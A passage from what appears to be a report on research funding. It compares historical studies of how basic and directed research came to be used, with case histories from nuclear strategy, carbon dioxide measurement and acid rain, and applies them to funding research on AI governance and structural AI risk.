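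The report's account of which research proved useful is closer to the wide form of the test than the report's reputation suggests. The scientific events that mattered to the most systems were in information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Scientists did most of this work independently of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems design engineers faced. The report also finds that having a specific application in mind was not enough to predict use. It probably mattered more that the scientist knew which engineers needed the knowledge and that those engineers knew who was working on the problem. These scientists had addressees, meaning a group of people with a known difficulty, though nobody in the group needed to have a choice pending.

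Even in the study most favourable to directed research, about two fifths of the events were not aimed at a specific system's requirement. A funder using the strict form of the test would have struggled to name a choice that those events would inform.

Some of the important scientific contributions also came from people who the recognised experts of the day thought were wrong. In the cases the teams sampled, the scientist broke with those peers, moved elsewhere and found new money. An addressee who had asked those experts for advice would probably have said the work would change nothing. The report concludes that every field needs more than one source of funding. This is also a good reason for funders not to all apply the addressee test in the same way with the same advisers.

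### The reply from the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation commissioned its own tracing study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), which covers five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them). Researchers charted the main events behind each one, going back as far as the 1850s. They classed work as "non-mission" if the search for knowledge had motivated it without special regard for its application. About 70% of the events were non-mission, and the number of these peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

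Much of the dispute since has been about how many years each study covered. The article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine gives enough figures to estimate how much this mattered. Twenty years before the innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 events were non-mission and that the other 30 all followed the mission-oriented timetable. A study that looked back only 20 years would find 21 non-mission events and about 19 others, so it would report a non-mission share of 53% instead of 70%. The shorter window therefore explains a fall from 70% to about half, but not a fall to 0.3%.

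The choice of technologies explains some of the rest. Hindsight's teams mostly studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon, while the TRACES researchers studied things that had not existed before. The TRACES researchers also stopped counting at the moment of innovation, and a good deal of engineering usually comes after that. Their teams classified events independently and with less detailed rules, and could easily have categorized the same work differently from Hindsight's teams. Each study's result also suited its sponsor. Abbate (2025), in *Applied Science as a Political Construct*, a history of applied science at the NSF, argues that disputes about the term "applied science" have reflected fields competing for status and governments pursuing economic or social aims.

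The article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends Hindsight's 20-year window. If older science had been the main source of these weapons, events should have become more numerous towards the start of the window, but they became much rarer. The article concludes that basic science plays only a small role once the first version of an engineering-intensive system exists. The argument is reasonable, but the Hindsight teams relied on hundreds of people searching old files and their own memories. Both become less complete with age, so the method may explain some of the decline.

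If the share of undirected work depends on a technology's maturity, TRACES is the closer comparison for structural AI risk. Nobody has a working method for keeping people in control of an economy run largely by AI, so researchers have no earlier version to improve.

### Heart surgery and newborn babies

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time to "zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, feared that his administration would apply the lessons of weapons research to medicine. Their paper *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974) lists the stories that scientists liked to tell in reply. Karl Landsteiner discovered blood groups while studying basic immunology, with no plan to make transfusions safe, and a collector's study of colour variation in butterfly wings eventually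 led to the discovery of the Rh factor in human blood. Comroe and Dripps thought such stories were a poor basis for national policy. They also criticised the earlier tracing studies because their researchers had picked their own cases.

Comroe and Dripps asked about 40 physicians to list the most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945, then had 40 to 50 specialists vote on the list. Almost all of the specialists ranked open-heart surgery first. With the help of consultants, Comroe and Dripps identified 137 bodies of knowledge that the top ten advances had required, examined about 4,000 articles, and selected 529 as essential. They published the results in *Science* in 1976. Of those 529 articles, 41% were not clinically oriented when they were written, and 62% reported basic research.

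Comroe and Dripps's account of open-heart surgery shows how the tracing worked. A surgeon cannot operate on a still, open heart without a machine to pump and oxygenate the patient's blood. John Gibbon spent about 15 years developing such a machine with that purpose in mind. He started in 1934, when pure heparin became available, because without an anticoagulant the blood would have clotted in the pump. Heparin had come from a basic physiological study of clotting. Comroe and Dripps set no limit on how far back they went, and they traced the electrocardiogram, which surgeons need for diagnosis, to Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752.

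The two percentages measure different things. Comroe and Dripps called an article clinically oriented if its author mentioned an interest in a disease anywhere in it, however briefly, except in speculation at the end. They called it basic if its author tried to find the mechanism behind an effect as well as describe it. Since 62% of the articles were basic and only 41% lacked a clinical interest, at least 21% must have been both basic and clinically oriented, which puts them in Pasteur's cell. Quoting 62% as the share of useful research that began without a use in view therefore overstates it, and 41% is the better figure. Even that depends on what authors chose to write, because someone who had patients in mind but did not mention them would count as undirected.

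In *From Bedside to Bench* (2003), Grant, Green and Mason tried to repeat the original study for intensive care of newborn babies. They surveyed doctors, nurses and managers across the UK to find the leading advances, and chose five for further study, including mechanical ventilation and steroids given to mothers before a premature birth. If they applied the phrase "essential body of knowledge" strictly, every advance had the same history, from a basic discovery through animal and human trials to practice. If they applied it loosely, the history extended into engineering and statistics with no obvious place to stop. They also found no repeatable way to decide which articles were essential, and concluded that the original study was not "repeatable, reliable or valid".

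Grant and colleagues used citations instead of expert judgement. They collected recent articles on each of the five advances, took the 5% of earlier papers that those articles cited most, and repeated the step until they had four generations of papers. Only between 2% and 21% of the research behind the advances was basic, and the lag was about 17 years. They warn against overinterpreting this result. Citations also tend to miss foundational discoveries, since a paper on ventilating babies is unlikely to cite the discovery of oxygen.

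| Study | How far back it looked | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | About 20 years | Basic research outside any mission agency's programme | 0.3% |
| TRACES | Over a century | Research without special regard for its application | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | No limit | Articles that showed no interest in a disease | 41% |
| Comroe and Dripps | No limit | Articles that looked for a mechanism | 62% |
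| Grant and colleagues | About 17 years | Articles classed as basic, found through citations | 2% to 21% |

Studies with longer time windows report larger shares of basic research. Their definitions of "basic" vary just as much, so averaging the figures would be pointless.

People cited the original figure for years anyway. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reports that many people took it as a justification for funding laboratory research. UK research councils increased basic research from 42% of their spending in 1991/92 to 61% in 1998/99. Grant and colleagues do not claim that Comroe and Dripps's study caused this rise, but they note that people often cited the study in support of it. This looks like symbolic use of a study that its designers had explicitly addressed to "the makers of public policy".

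### Starting from the grants

All these tracing studies start from successes, a flaw that no choice of window can fix. Hindsight's teams acknowledged that they had studied only research whose results people had certainly used. Suppose that a funder supports 900 undirected projects, of which 10% prove useful, and 100 directed projects, of which 30% do. A tracing study would find 90 useful undirected projects and 30 useful directed ones, so 75% of the useful research would be undirected, even though each directed project was three times as likely to be useful. Someone deciding what to fund next needs to know the success rates, which tracing studies do not measure.

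Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat avoided the problem by starting from the grants. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (2017) follows about 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded over 27 years, including those that led nowhere. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced an article that a patent later cited. A grant's chance of being cited in a patent was not systematically related to whether its focus was basic or applied.

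This finding is the most useful one for a funder because it concerns what happens to a grant after it is awarded. It does not suggest that basic research is more or less likely than applied research to prove useful. But the NIH exists to improve health, and scientists who apply to it for basic research generally know which diseases their work might bear on. Many of its basic grants probably belong in Pasteur's cell, so the result is weak evidence about research with no use in view. A patent citation is also a modest sign of usefulness, because most patents never become products. Grants from the last years of the period had less time to collect citations.

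### Whether to sort research by motive

So far the argument has assumed that research should be classified by the researcher's aim at the outset. Venkatesh Narayanamurti, Tolu Odumosu and Lee Vinsel reject that assumption in *RIP*, a 2013 article in Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that Stokes kept the words "basic" and "applied" and described only the motives of individuals at one moment, so he missed what happened to their work afterwards. They propose the terms "discovery" and "invention" instead, and hold that each can lead to the other over decades.

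Their evidence is six related Nobel prizes in physics for work that underlies modern communications. The team at Bell Labs that discovered the transistor effect had to invent a transistor to demonstrate it. Later engineers built layered semiconductors to make faster devices and better lasers. Other physicists used such layers to study how electrons behave in two dimensions, and found particles that appeared to carry a third of an electron's charge. That discovery helped produce transistors for mobile phones. Sorting each project as basic or applied would have hidden how much the projects depended on one another.

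The criticism is fair as history, and it explains why the tracing studies had such trouble with their categories. It helps funders less, because they have to decide before the cycle has run, knowing little beyond what the applicant hopes to learn and why it might matter. Narayanamurti and his co-authors recommend government support for long-term projects with "clear public utility", and somebody has to judge that utility in advance. Their sample also consists entirely of Nobel prizes. Still, a project that moves between discovery and invention may acquire an addressee after it starts, so a researcher who applies the test only at the start could misjudge it.

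Klahr, a psychologist, concludes that Stokes did not rank the cells of his grid. Many of Stokes's admirers have redrawn it with arrows pointing towards Pasteur's cell, as if all research should aim for it. One article on business schools suggests that staff who pursue only understanding or only use should probably not work in a professional school. Stokes drew no such arrows. His second diagram, which few people cite, shows pure basic and pure applied work each developing along its own path and sometimes meeting in use-inspired research, with influence running in both directions.

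Klahr is probably right about the diagrams, but Stokes did single out Pasteur's cell, use-inspired basic research, arguing that recognising its importance could be the basis of a new agreement between scientists and government. Narayanamurti and colleagues read Stokes as believing that scientists work best in that cell, a reading Klahr calls a mistake. A funder can accept that Pasteur's cell is the easiest kind of basic research to justify to taxpayers without concluding that the other cells are worth less.

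The unnamed cell matters to structural AI risk. Suppose a researcher records each year which decisions a sample of firms and public offices hand over to software. The record tests no theory, and at first no official is waiting for it. If a parliament later wants to know how far people have lost control of such decisions, it will need a baseline, which nobody can collect afterwards. This work would fail the strict form of the test, but it would pass the wide form if the researcher named the body likely to need the baseline.

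### When funders made the question compulsory

British funders tried a mild version of the addressee test on a whole research system. From 2009 the UK research councils, which fund university research with public money, required applicants to attach a short statement that became known as "Pathways to Impact". It explained who might benefit from the research, how, and what the applicant would do to help this happen. A 2006 report to the government had urged the councils to increase their economic impact and demonstrate it better. The councils also hoped that researchers would think about users earlier.

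Many academics objected. In 2009 a group publicly urged peer reviewers to disregard the statements, arguing that nobody can foresee the consequences of fundamental research. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer later interviewed about 50 academics at one British and one Australian university, and many described exaggerating or inventing likely benefits in such statements to win funding. UK Research and Innovation, which now runs the councils, dropped the requirement in March 2020, explaining that impact was now considered throughout the application and a separate statement was no longer necessary. The government was also promising at the time to cut paperwork for scientists.

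The statements left out the central parts of the addressee test. Applicants named beneficiaries but did not have to list the possible results, including unwelcome ones, or write down what anyone would do after each. An applicant could therefore describe how a ministry would benefit without asking whether it would act differently if the study failed. Applicants also had a reason to exaggerate because they were competing for money, and they had little to lose by being wrong because the benefits were years away. A researcher who fills in the sheet privately has no such reason and can drop a weak project without harming anyone.

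The interviews covered two universities and cannot show whether the requirement changed which research the councils funded. The requirement may also have led some applicants to call a user they would otherwise have ignored. But the interviews do suggest that funders who want honest answers should not count the quality of the story when choosing between applications. A funder could instead ask for a prediction it can check later, and look at how an applicant's earlier predictions turned out.

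### From weapons and medicine to social research

None of this evidence comes from research on institutions. Hindsight's final report states that it did not address the value of research in the behavioural, environmental or social sciences. Research on institutions is also much harder to trace. An engineer can take a missile apart, find a transistor and look up who invented it, but nobody can take a policy apart in this way. The officials Carol Weiss studied could not say which of their ideas had come from research, so they could not help anyone trace them.

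Comroe and Dripps mention a 1971 study in which Karl Deutsch and two co-authors analyzed 62 major advances in social science since 1900 and concluded that practical demands or conflicts had stimulated most of them. This fits Stokes's account of Pasteur better than Bush's account of basic research. It also fits the wide form of the test better than the strict form, since a conflict can prompt a new theory without presenting anyone with a defined choice. But Deutsch and his co-authors chose the advances themselves, a weakness Comroe and Dripps complained of in all such studies.

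Physical and medical discoveries may also last longer than social findings. Landsteiner's blood groups applied to Gibbon's patients as well as to his own. An estimate of how firms respond to cheaper automation may stop being accurate once the technology or the law changes, so people have less time to find an unexpected use for it. Concepts and methods of measurement probably last longer than estimates, so funders have reason to be more patient with them.

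Medical findings can also go unused for a long time. Grant and colleagues found that clinicians had known for some time about giving steroids to mothers at risk of premature birth. Doctors adopted the treatment widely only after a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of earlier trials. The gain came from getting people to act on existing studies, and it depended on statistical methods that other researchers had developed for combining trials of any kind.

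Time lags are the hardest problem for using these histories to justify undirected research on structural AI risk. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovations. If AI displaces people from economic and political life within the next two decades, undirected research begun today would, at that pace, arrive too late to help. The undirected work that could still help probably exists already in economics, political theory and the study of institutions, written without AI in mind. The Hindsight report recommended periodically surveying research in each field and consolidating the results in a form that engineers could use. An economist could do the same for the older literature on how people lose control of institutions, and legislators drafting rules on AI would be a plausible addressee.

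## Case histories: diagnoses of large-scale risks and the decisions they reached

Policies are hard to trace back to research, so historians can instead start from one diagnosis of a danger and follow it forward to the people who acted on it or ignored it. Historians and official reviewers have done this for nuclear strategy, the first plan to control atomic weapons internationally, the measurement of carbon dioxide in the air, and American research on acid rain. In all four cases, the harm came from many actors responding to one another or adding to a common problem, so these cases resemble structural AI risk more closely than a missile or a heart operation does.

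### Nuclear strategy

When the United States began planning around nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, it had not settled what they were for. Armies had existed to win wars, but a nuclear war might not be worth winning. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, calls the first proposals naive or reckless. Some people proposed handing nuclear materials to an international authority, and others proposed attacking while only the United States had the bomb.

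The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that became an independent non-profit in 1948 and worked mainly for the US Air Force, assigned mathematicians, economists and political scientists to the problem. Over about fifteen years, they and researchers close to them developed two ideas that strategists still use. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. There is crisis stability if neither side would gain by striking first.

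A planner should count how many bombers would survive a surprise attack, as well as how many there are. Suppose one country keeps 1,000 bombers on a few known airfields, and another keeps 100 where no enemy can find them. A surprise attack could destroy the first country's whole force, even though it is larger. Its rival is therefore tempted to strike early, and its own leaders are tempted to use the bombers before they lose them. The danger comes from how the forces are arranged, much as interlocking railway timetables may have hurried Europe into war in 1914.

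A researcher proposing a general theory of deterrence in 1948 could not have filled in the right-hand column of the sheet, because no general faced a decision that depended on whether game theory could explain threats. The strict form of the addressee test would therefore have rejected the project.

RAND's study of overseas bomber bases would have passed the strict form of the addressee test, because it had a named addressee with a real choice to make. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to put the bases. Albert Wohlstetter, the analyst who took on the question, concluded that it mattered more whether the bombers would survive a Soviet attack, and the Air Force changed its plans within about three years. His 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" made the general argument about surviving a first strike. A sheet filled in for the test at the first meeting would have listed possible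 bases, but the most useful finding was that the Air Force had asked too narrow a question. Wohlstetter could pursue that finding because the Air Force paid RAND under a broad contract that left its analysts free to redefine a problem.

The wider ideas took longer to reach decision-makers. They arrived with several RAND analysts who joined the Department of Defense after Robert McNamara became secretary in 1961, thirteen years after RAND became independent. Wallsten also describes the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as built on this work. The 1972 Soviet-American treaty limiting missile defences is a clearer example of their influence, because it helped each side keep its ability to retaliate.

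This history mostly supports the wide form of the addressee test. RAND's theorists had a likely user and regular contact with it even when no decision was pending, and a sceptic could have examined that route from research to use in 1948.

Wallsten tells the story to argue for a similar institute for AI, but also describes RAND's failures. Its analysts assumed that people behave rationally and predictably, which contributed to disastrous misjudgements in Vietnam. Engineers' improvisation and lessons from near misses did more to prevent nuclear accidents than the strategists' theories. Nobody can know whether the same ideas would have emerged without RAND. The theorists were also thinking of two main rivals who could roughly observe each other's forces, whereas AI involves dozens of states and thousands of companies whose capabilities are hard to see.

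### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

In March 1946, a group of American officials and scientists proposed a way to prevent a nuclear arms race. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, led its consultants. Their report recommended an international authority that would control uranium and run every dangerous stage of nuclear production itself, because the consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could police rival national programmes.

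The plan easily passes the strict form of the test. The US government had asked for advice and had to present a proposal to the United Nations that summer, and it would have proposed something else if the consultants had found international control technically impossible.

Experts were also available to design the American plan for international control of nuclear weapons. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, calls it the most serious plan of its kind and credits the technical brilliance of people such as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, nearly wrecked it. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations, then distorted it and argued for it poorly. His additions included a rule that no country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and tested its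 own bomb in 1949.

Dafoe emphasises how much depended on individuals and concludes that experts need the trust of whoever has power "in the room". A better advocate might still have failed, because the Soviet Union would probably have refused the plan whatever the consultants found. It was already working on a bomb, and the plan asked it to stop and to accept foreign control of its mines while the United States still had the only nuclear weapons.

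The case supports neither form very well. The strict form would have passed a study whose named addressee could not deliver the result alone. The wide form would have required a route that included Soviet agreement, a step anybody could question. Even so, doubt about that step would have been a poor reason to stop the work, because a small chance of avoiding the arms race was worth a few months of a committee's time. The wide form would have been more useful for deciding what to study next, such as which terms the Soviet government might accept.

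Some of the preparation for 1946 came from fiction, to which no funder would have applied the addressee test. Dafoe notes that H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, see in advance that a world with such weapons would need global control.

### Carbon dioxide

In the mid-1950s Charles David Keeling, a young geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, measured carbon dioxide in wild parts of California and was surprised to find nearly the same value, about 310 parts per million, wherever the air was clean. Earlier measurements had varied so much that few scientists had thought to look for a stable background level.

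His research director raised money for the early work from a foundation that car and oil companies had set up to study smog. The application mentioned that carbon dioxide might one day affect the climate, but this probably made no difference to the funding decision. The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024), a history of the project's funding, calls the greenhouse effect an obscure and speculative topic at the time and concludes: "This was not research any foundation or agency had good reason to support."

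A sheet filled in for Keeling in 1956 would have had two main rows, one for rising carbon dioxide and one for a steady level. Neither result would have changed what any government did, so the work fails the strict form of the addressee test.

The proposal to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea has a good case under the wide form of the addressee test. Roger Revelle and Hans Suess argued for the measurements at planning meetings for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort in 1957 and 1958. They ultimately wanted to understand how industrial emissions over the next 50 years would affect the climate. Keeling recalled that one aim was to establish a baseline that scientists could check 10 or 20 years later. Revelle and Suess named the people who would need the baseline and the question it would help to settle, though they did not name anyone who would act on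 the answer.

Keeling's instruments began recording atmospheric carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. By 1960 he had published evidence that the level was rising. He and his supporters spent much of the following decades keeping the programme running.

| Period | Threat | What kept the record going |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | The Geophysical Year's money ran out | Suess gave up about $10,000 intended for his own research |
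| 1963–64 | Congress cut science budgets, and the instrument broke down | The National Science Foundation (NSF) provided money after hard lobbying, but the record has a gap |
| Early 1970s | Further cuts threatened the programme and the observatory | The US agency for oceans and atmosphere took over the observatory in 1973 |
| 1981 | The NSF decided to end its support, and a new administration planned to stop the energy department's | Scripps's director appealed to the energy department, and Congress held a hearing that embarrassed the administration |
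| 2013 | Budget cuts nearly ended the work | Keeling's son Ralph raised donations through Twitter |

Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reports that Ralph Keeling's budget for the programme fell from about $700,000 a year to $350,000 after the NSF stopped contributing.

NSF officials wanted striking new results and regarded Keeling's measurements as routine. Keeling was asked to separate the "basic research" in his work from the "routine monitoring" so that another agency could pay for the monitoring, but he did not reply. *Keeling Curve Lessons*, published by his employer, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, adds that at one point he had to produce two new discoveries a year from the data. The officials who threatened the record were not usually asking whose decision it would change, and their test of novelty was harder on this work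 than the wide form of the addressee test would have been.

Official use began early but did not bring steady funding. In 1965, seven years after the measurements started, a presidential advisory panel recommended continuing them for at least several decades, but this secured only minimal funding for the next few years. By the early 1970s the curve was helping to launch a research programme on carbon dioxide and climate. In 1992, 34 years after the first reading on Mauna Loa, leaders of 155 countries signed the climate convention described in the National Academy of Sciences' *Climate Change Policy* (1993). Much other science and politics also contributed to the convention. Kalau (2026), in *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide*, reports that the level has risen from about 315 to more than 420 parts per million.

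Even the wide form might have led a funder to choose the wrong study. Revelle first favoured large surveys of the air and ocean about once a decade, which would have met the stated aim of a baseline. According to the Scripps account, such sparse measurements would have left open whether the rise was a random fluctuation or whether later readings were more reliable than earlier ones. The continuous record removed those doubts and also showed a yearly cycle as plants grow and decay. A funder who planned only for the stated aim would have had little reason to pay for continuous measurements.

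### Acid rain

Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980, after several years of public concern about lakes and forests in the north-east. Unlike Keeling, NAPAP had a request from Congress, ten years to answer it, and interim assessments planned for 1985, 1987 and 1989. One of its ten task groups was assigned to present the science so that officials could compare policy choices. According to the National Academies, the programme's annual budget grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987.

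*Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) describes how NAPAP lost sight of its addressee. A new director moved the programme away from policy and economics and towards natural science. The programme disbanded the assessment group and stopped paying for models that connected the science to policy options. In April 1987 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that the assessment due in 1985 had still not appeared. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987) told the programme to identify the economic information needed to assess the issue.

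The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) published its first assessment in September 1987. Critics generally accepted its science but objected to what the summary emphasised and left out. NAPAP never produced the second and third interim assessments, and it published its final synthesis only after Congress had passed the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. One congressional staff member called that synthesis "totally irrelevant" to the amendments. An official review board found that NAPAP had spent less than a tenth of its money on assessment and had little to offer on questions such as how the timing of controls would affect the economy.

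The dates support the criticism that the final synthesis came too late, but they do not show that Congress lacked the science. Peterson and Shriner (2004) reply in *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface* that researchers testified to Congress and gave hundreds of briefings during the 1980s, and that governments often act on findings before the final report appears. Both men had worked on the programme's forest research, so they were defending their own record. But Congress also had a separate policy study, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Acid Rain and Transported Air Pollutants* (1984), six years before it acted. Kulp, NAPAP's former research director, set out the programme's findings in his article *Acid Rain* while Congress was still debating the bills.

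Finishing the synthesis on time might not have changed the main decision. NAPAP found that acid rain had made some lakes and streams acidic, but it found no evidence of crop damage or widespread forest damage. Congress still ordered a cut of ten million tons a year in sulphur dioxide emissions. A reference article from EBSCO attributes the law's passage largely to political changes in 1989 and 1990, including a new Senate majority leader who supported clean-air legislation. Johnson's *Confronting Acid Rain* instead credits the research programme with the new rules. The political explanation fits the timing better, since much of the science had been available for years. A timely assessment could more plausibly have influenced details such as how quickly power stations had to comply.

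NAPAP met only part of the strict form of the test. It had a named addressee and a date, but Congress had not said what it would do after each possible result. The 1980 law called for action against harmful effects without specifying how much harm would trigger which action.

Pielke and Betsill contrast this with the ozone layer, where Congress did decide in advance. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published evidence that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1977, while the science was still uncertain, Congress passed a law requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that its head judged could reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer and so endanger public health.

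In 1980 the EPA acknowledged the danger. The next administration did not want new rules, and a 1982 study suggested that the threat was smaller than previously thought. Two members of Congress tried and failed to remove the trigger from the law. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then sued the EPA for not acting. In the 1985 settlement the agency agreed to do more research, take part in international workshops and support the international convention on ozone. In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to strict limits on the gases.

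Pielke and Betsill think that, without the 1977 law, the administration could plausibly have kept citing uncertainty as a reason to stay out of the negotiations. They acknowledge that the problem was easier than most, because substitutes were available and only a few large companies made the gases. Still, this case supports the strict form better than the other histories here do. The economist's route for a measure of human influence ended in the same kind of trigger.

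The part of NAPAP that stayed useful longest was its 1980s survey of lakes and streams across the country, not its policy assessment. The programme ran the survey because nobody knew how many of them were acidic. Scientists later used it as a baseline to check whether the 1990 law was working, and a 2002 report found a large and widespread fall in sulphur reaching the ground in rain. The survey supports the wide form because it served a regulatory scheme that did not exist when the researchers took the samples.

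### Dead ends

These histories are a biased sample. People remember Keeling because carbon dioxide turned out to matter, and RAND because its vocabulary lasted. Historians rarely write about similar work that led nowhere, and the tracing studies have the same bias.

The bias affects some kinds of research more than others. NAPAP had a statutory mandate and cost about half a billion dollars, so auditors and a review board examined it, and its failings are well documented. Pielke and Betsill quote a description of the later literature as a "cottage industry of retrospective studies". No one audits a geochemist whose cheap measurements lead to nothing. The remembered cases of policy-driven research therefore include failures, while the remembered cases of foundational inquiry are mostly successes. Comparing them will favor foundational inquiry even if the two kinds of work succeed equally often.

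At least one documented project very close to Keeling's work was a dead end. In 1954 scientists at a conference in Stockholm agreed on the need for a network of stations to measure gases that crops use. They gave priority to carbon dioxide, partly because it might alter the climate. Educational institutions paid for 15 stations across Scandinavia. The readings varied from place to place and day to day, because a factory, a forest or a flock of sheep upwind could change them. One expert called it "almost hopeless" to estimate long-term changes in the atmosphere this way. The data were useless for studying global warming, although they may have interested meteorologists and agricultural scientists. The American Institute of Physics's account includes the episode because it explains what Keeling did better.

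David Slade ran a climate programme at the US energy department whose budget doubled three times between 1977 and 1980. He planned to spend $20 million to $30 million a year on research into the greenhouse effect. Scientists complained of delays, and a member of his own staff said that carbon dioxide had been "meetinged to death". The incoming administration removed him in 1981 and ended the programme, apart from its carbon dioxide monitoring. The case shows how politics can stop research, but it is weak evidence about whether the research would have been useful.

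The Scandinavian network is more instructive because the addressee test could hardly have distinguished it from Keeling's project. In the mid-1950s neither had a decision-maker waiting, so both fail the strict form. Both could have offered the same route, from a baseline to an understanding of the climate, so both could pass the wide form. They differed in whether their methods could detect a rise in carbon dioxide. Like the invented forecast that was right only 60% of the time, a study is worthless if it would return much the same scattered readings whether carbon dioxide was rising or steady. A researcher could add this to the sheet by asking whether the method can distinguish between the rows. In 1954 nobody knew, and Keeling found out by collecting air in flasks in the wilderness. A cheap trial of the method was a better next step than approving or rejecting the full programme.

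The Scandinavian scientists eventually corrected the flaws in their techniques, but Keeling thought many years might have passed before anyone else produced data as good as his. By that estimate, he gave governments the evidence years earlier than they would otherwise have had it. The extra time is worth a great deal if governments use it, but much less if they wait.

A fairer test of foundational inquiry would start from everything a funder paid for, as the study of US health research grants did. A historian could do this with the projects funded for the International Geophysical Year, which included Keeling's and many that are now forgotten.

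## AI governance researchers on what their research is for

Nobody has followed up every funded AI governance project, so researchers have no success rates to base their arguments on. They rely on experience and judgement, and they disagree about who will use their work and how soon.

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes three kinds of work: clarifying the problem, identifying who could act and by what means, and proposing particular policies. The reviewer found more organised literature on the problem than on drafting proposals. A forecast of how fast AI will advance, for instance, clarifies the problem but has no obvious addressee. The reviewer defends such work because the answers determine which policies are suitable, so it can still inform decisions, though indirectly.

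### Research as preparation

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe explains the value of research with what he calls an asset-decision model. Research produces assets that people such as chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state later draw on to make decisions. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also competent advisers, a shared sense of the risks, and the credibility and contacts that get an adviser a hearing.

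Dafoe contrasts two views of which assets matter most. Under the product model, a project's value lies in the written answer it produces. This suits an already defined problem, such as finding a vaccine for Covid-19. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from what the work does for the people in the field. They gain expertise and authority, newcomers join, and research centres train junior staff and place them in useful jobs. Dafoe estimates that "perhaps ~80%" of the value lies outside the written product.

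His best argument concerns the international control of AI. Nobody knows which governments will be involved, what the dangers will look like, or what inspectors will be able to monitor, so he predicts that any blueprint written many years ahead will almost certainly fail. But someone who has tried to write one will know where the difficulties lie and can adapt when negotiations begin. The options do not exist yet, so this researcher cannot fill in the right-hand column of the sheet, but is preparing to be the person the addressee asks for advice.

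The 80% is a judgement that Dafoe supports with examples. It would be hard to measure even with good records, because the assets work together. Suppose a written answer alone would improve a decision by 2, a trusted adviser alone would also improve it by 2, and the two together would improve it by 10. The adviser's share is 8 of the 10, or 80%, if the answer is counted first, but only 20% if the adviser is counted first. The figure is more useful as a claim that a paper achieves little without people to explain it. Paul Hill's evaluation of federal education law fits that claim, since it succeeded partly because he had worked in Congress.

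Field building is little help in choosing between studies, since almost any serious project trains the person who does it. If two projects would teach a junior researcher equally much, the one with an addressee is better. Dafoe comes close to this view when he suggests that it may still be best to emphasise good research products, much as governments award grants on scientific merit while justifying the spending by its side benefits.

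Dafoe's argument is stronger for a funder who makes many grants. Structural risks are spread over many possible scenarios, so he wants a varied portfolio that includes expertise in competition policy and international security. A funder who applied the strict form of the test to each application might fund many studies of this year's bills but have no experts on inspections when a treaty negotiation opened.

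GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, combines both models. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director, Ben Garfinkel, treats AI's transformation of the world as already under way and asks how decision-makers can steer it. Several of the centre's studies have clear addressees. One compares the cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and another advises the US Department of Labor on measuring AI's effects on jobs. GovAI also lends staff to the British government and the OECD and runs three-month fellowships, which received 18,000 applications in 2025 for about 80 places.

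About 60% of former GovAI fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. This is the closest thing to evidence for the field-building model, but it is weak, because GovAI has more than 200 applicants for each place and can pick people who would probably have found such jobs anyway. Comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give better evidence. Even that comparison would not show whether those jobs lead to better decisions.

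### Fourteen scholars and a shared vocabulary

Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that the field has the ideas its experts would need. His simplest example is the phrase "AI safety", which can mean getting systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, testing them for dangerous capabilities, making them reliable, or designing institutions to govern them. Delegates at international summits use the phrase in all four senses and talk past one another.

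He identifies three gaps in the research. Few studies test whether any governance measure changes what AI companies do. Methods for checking that states or firms are keeping an agreement are still mostly proposals. Models of competition between developers, such as the racing models discussed earlier, are supported by little data and have not produced concepts that policymakers can use.

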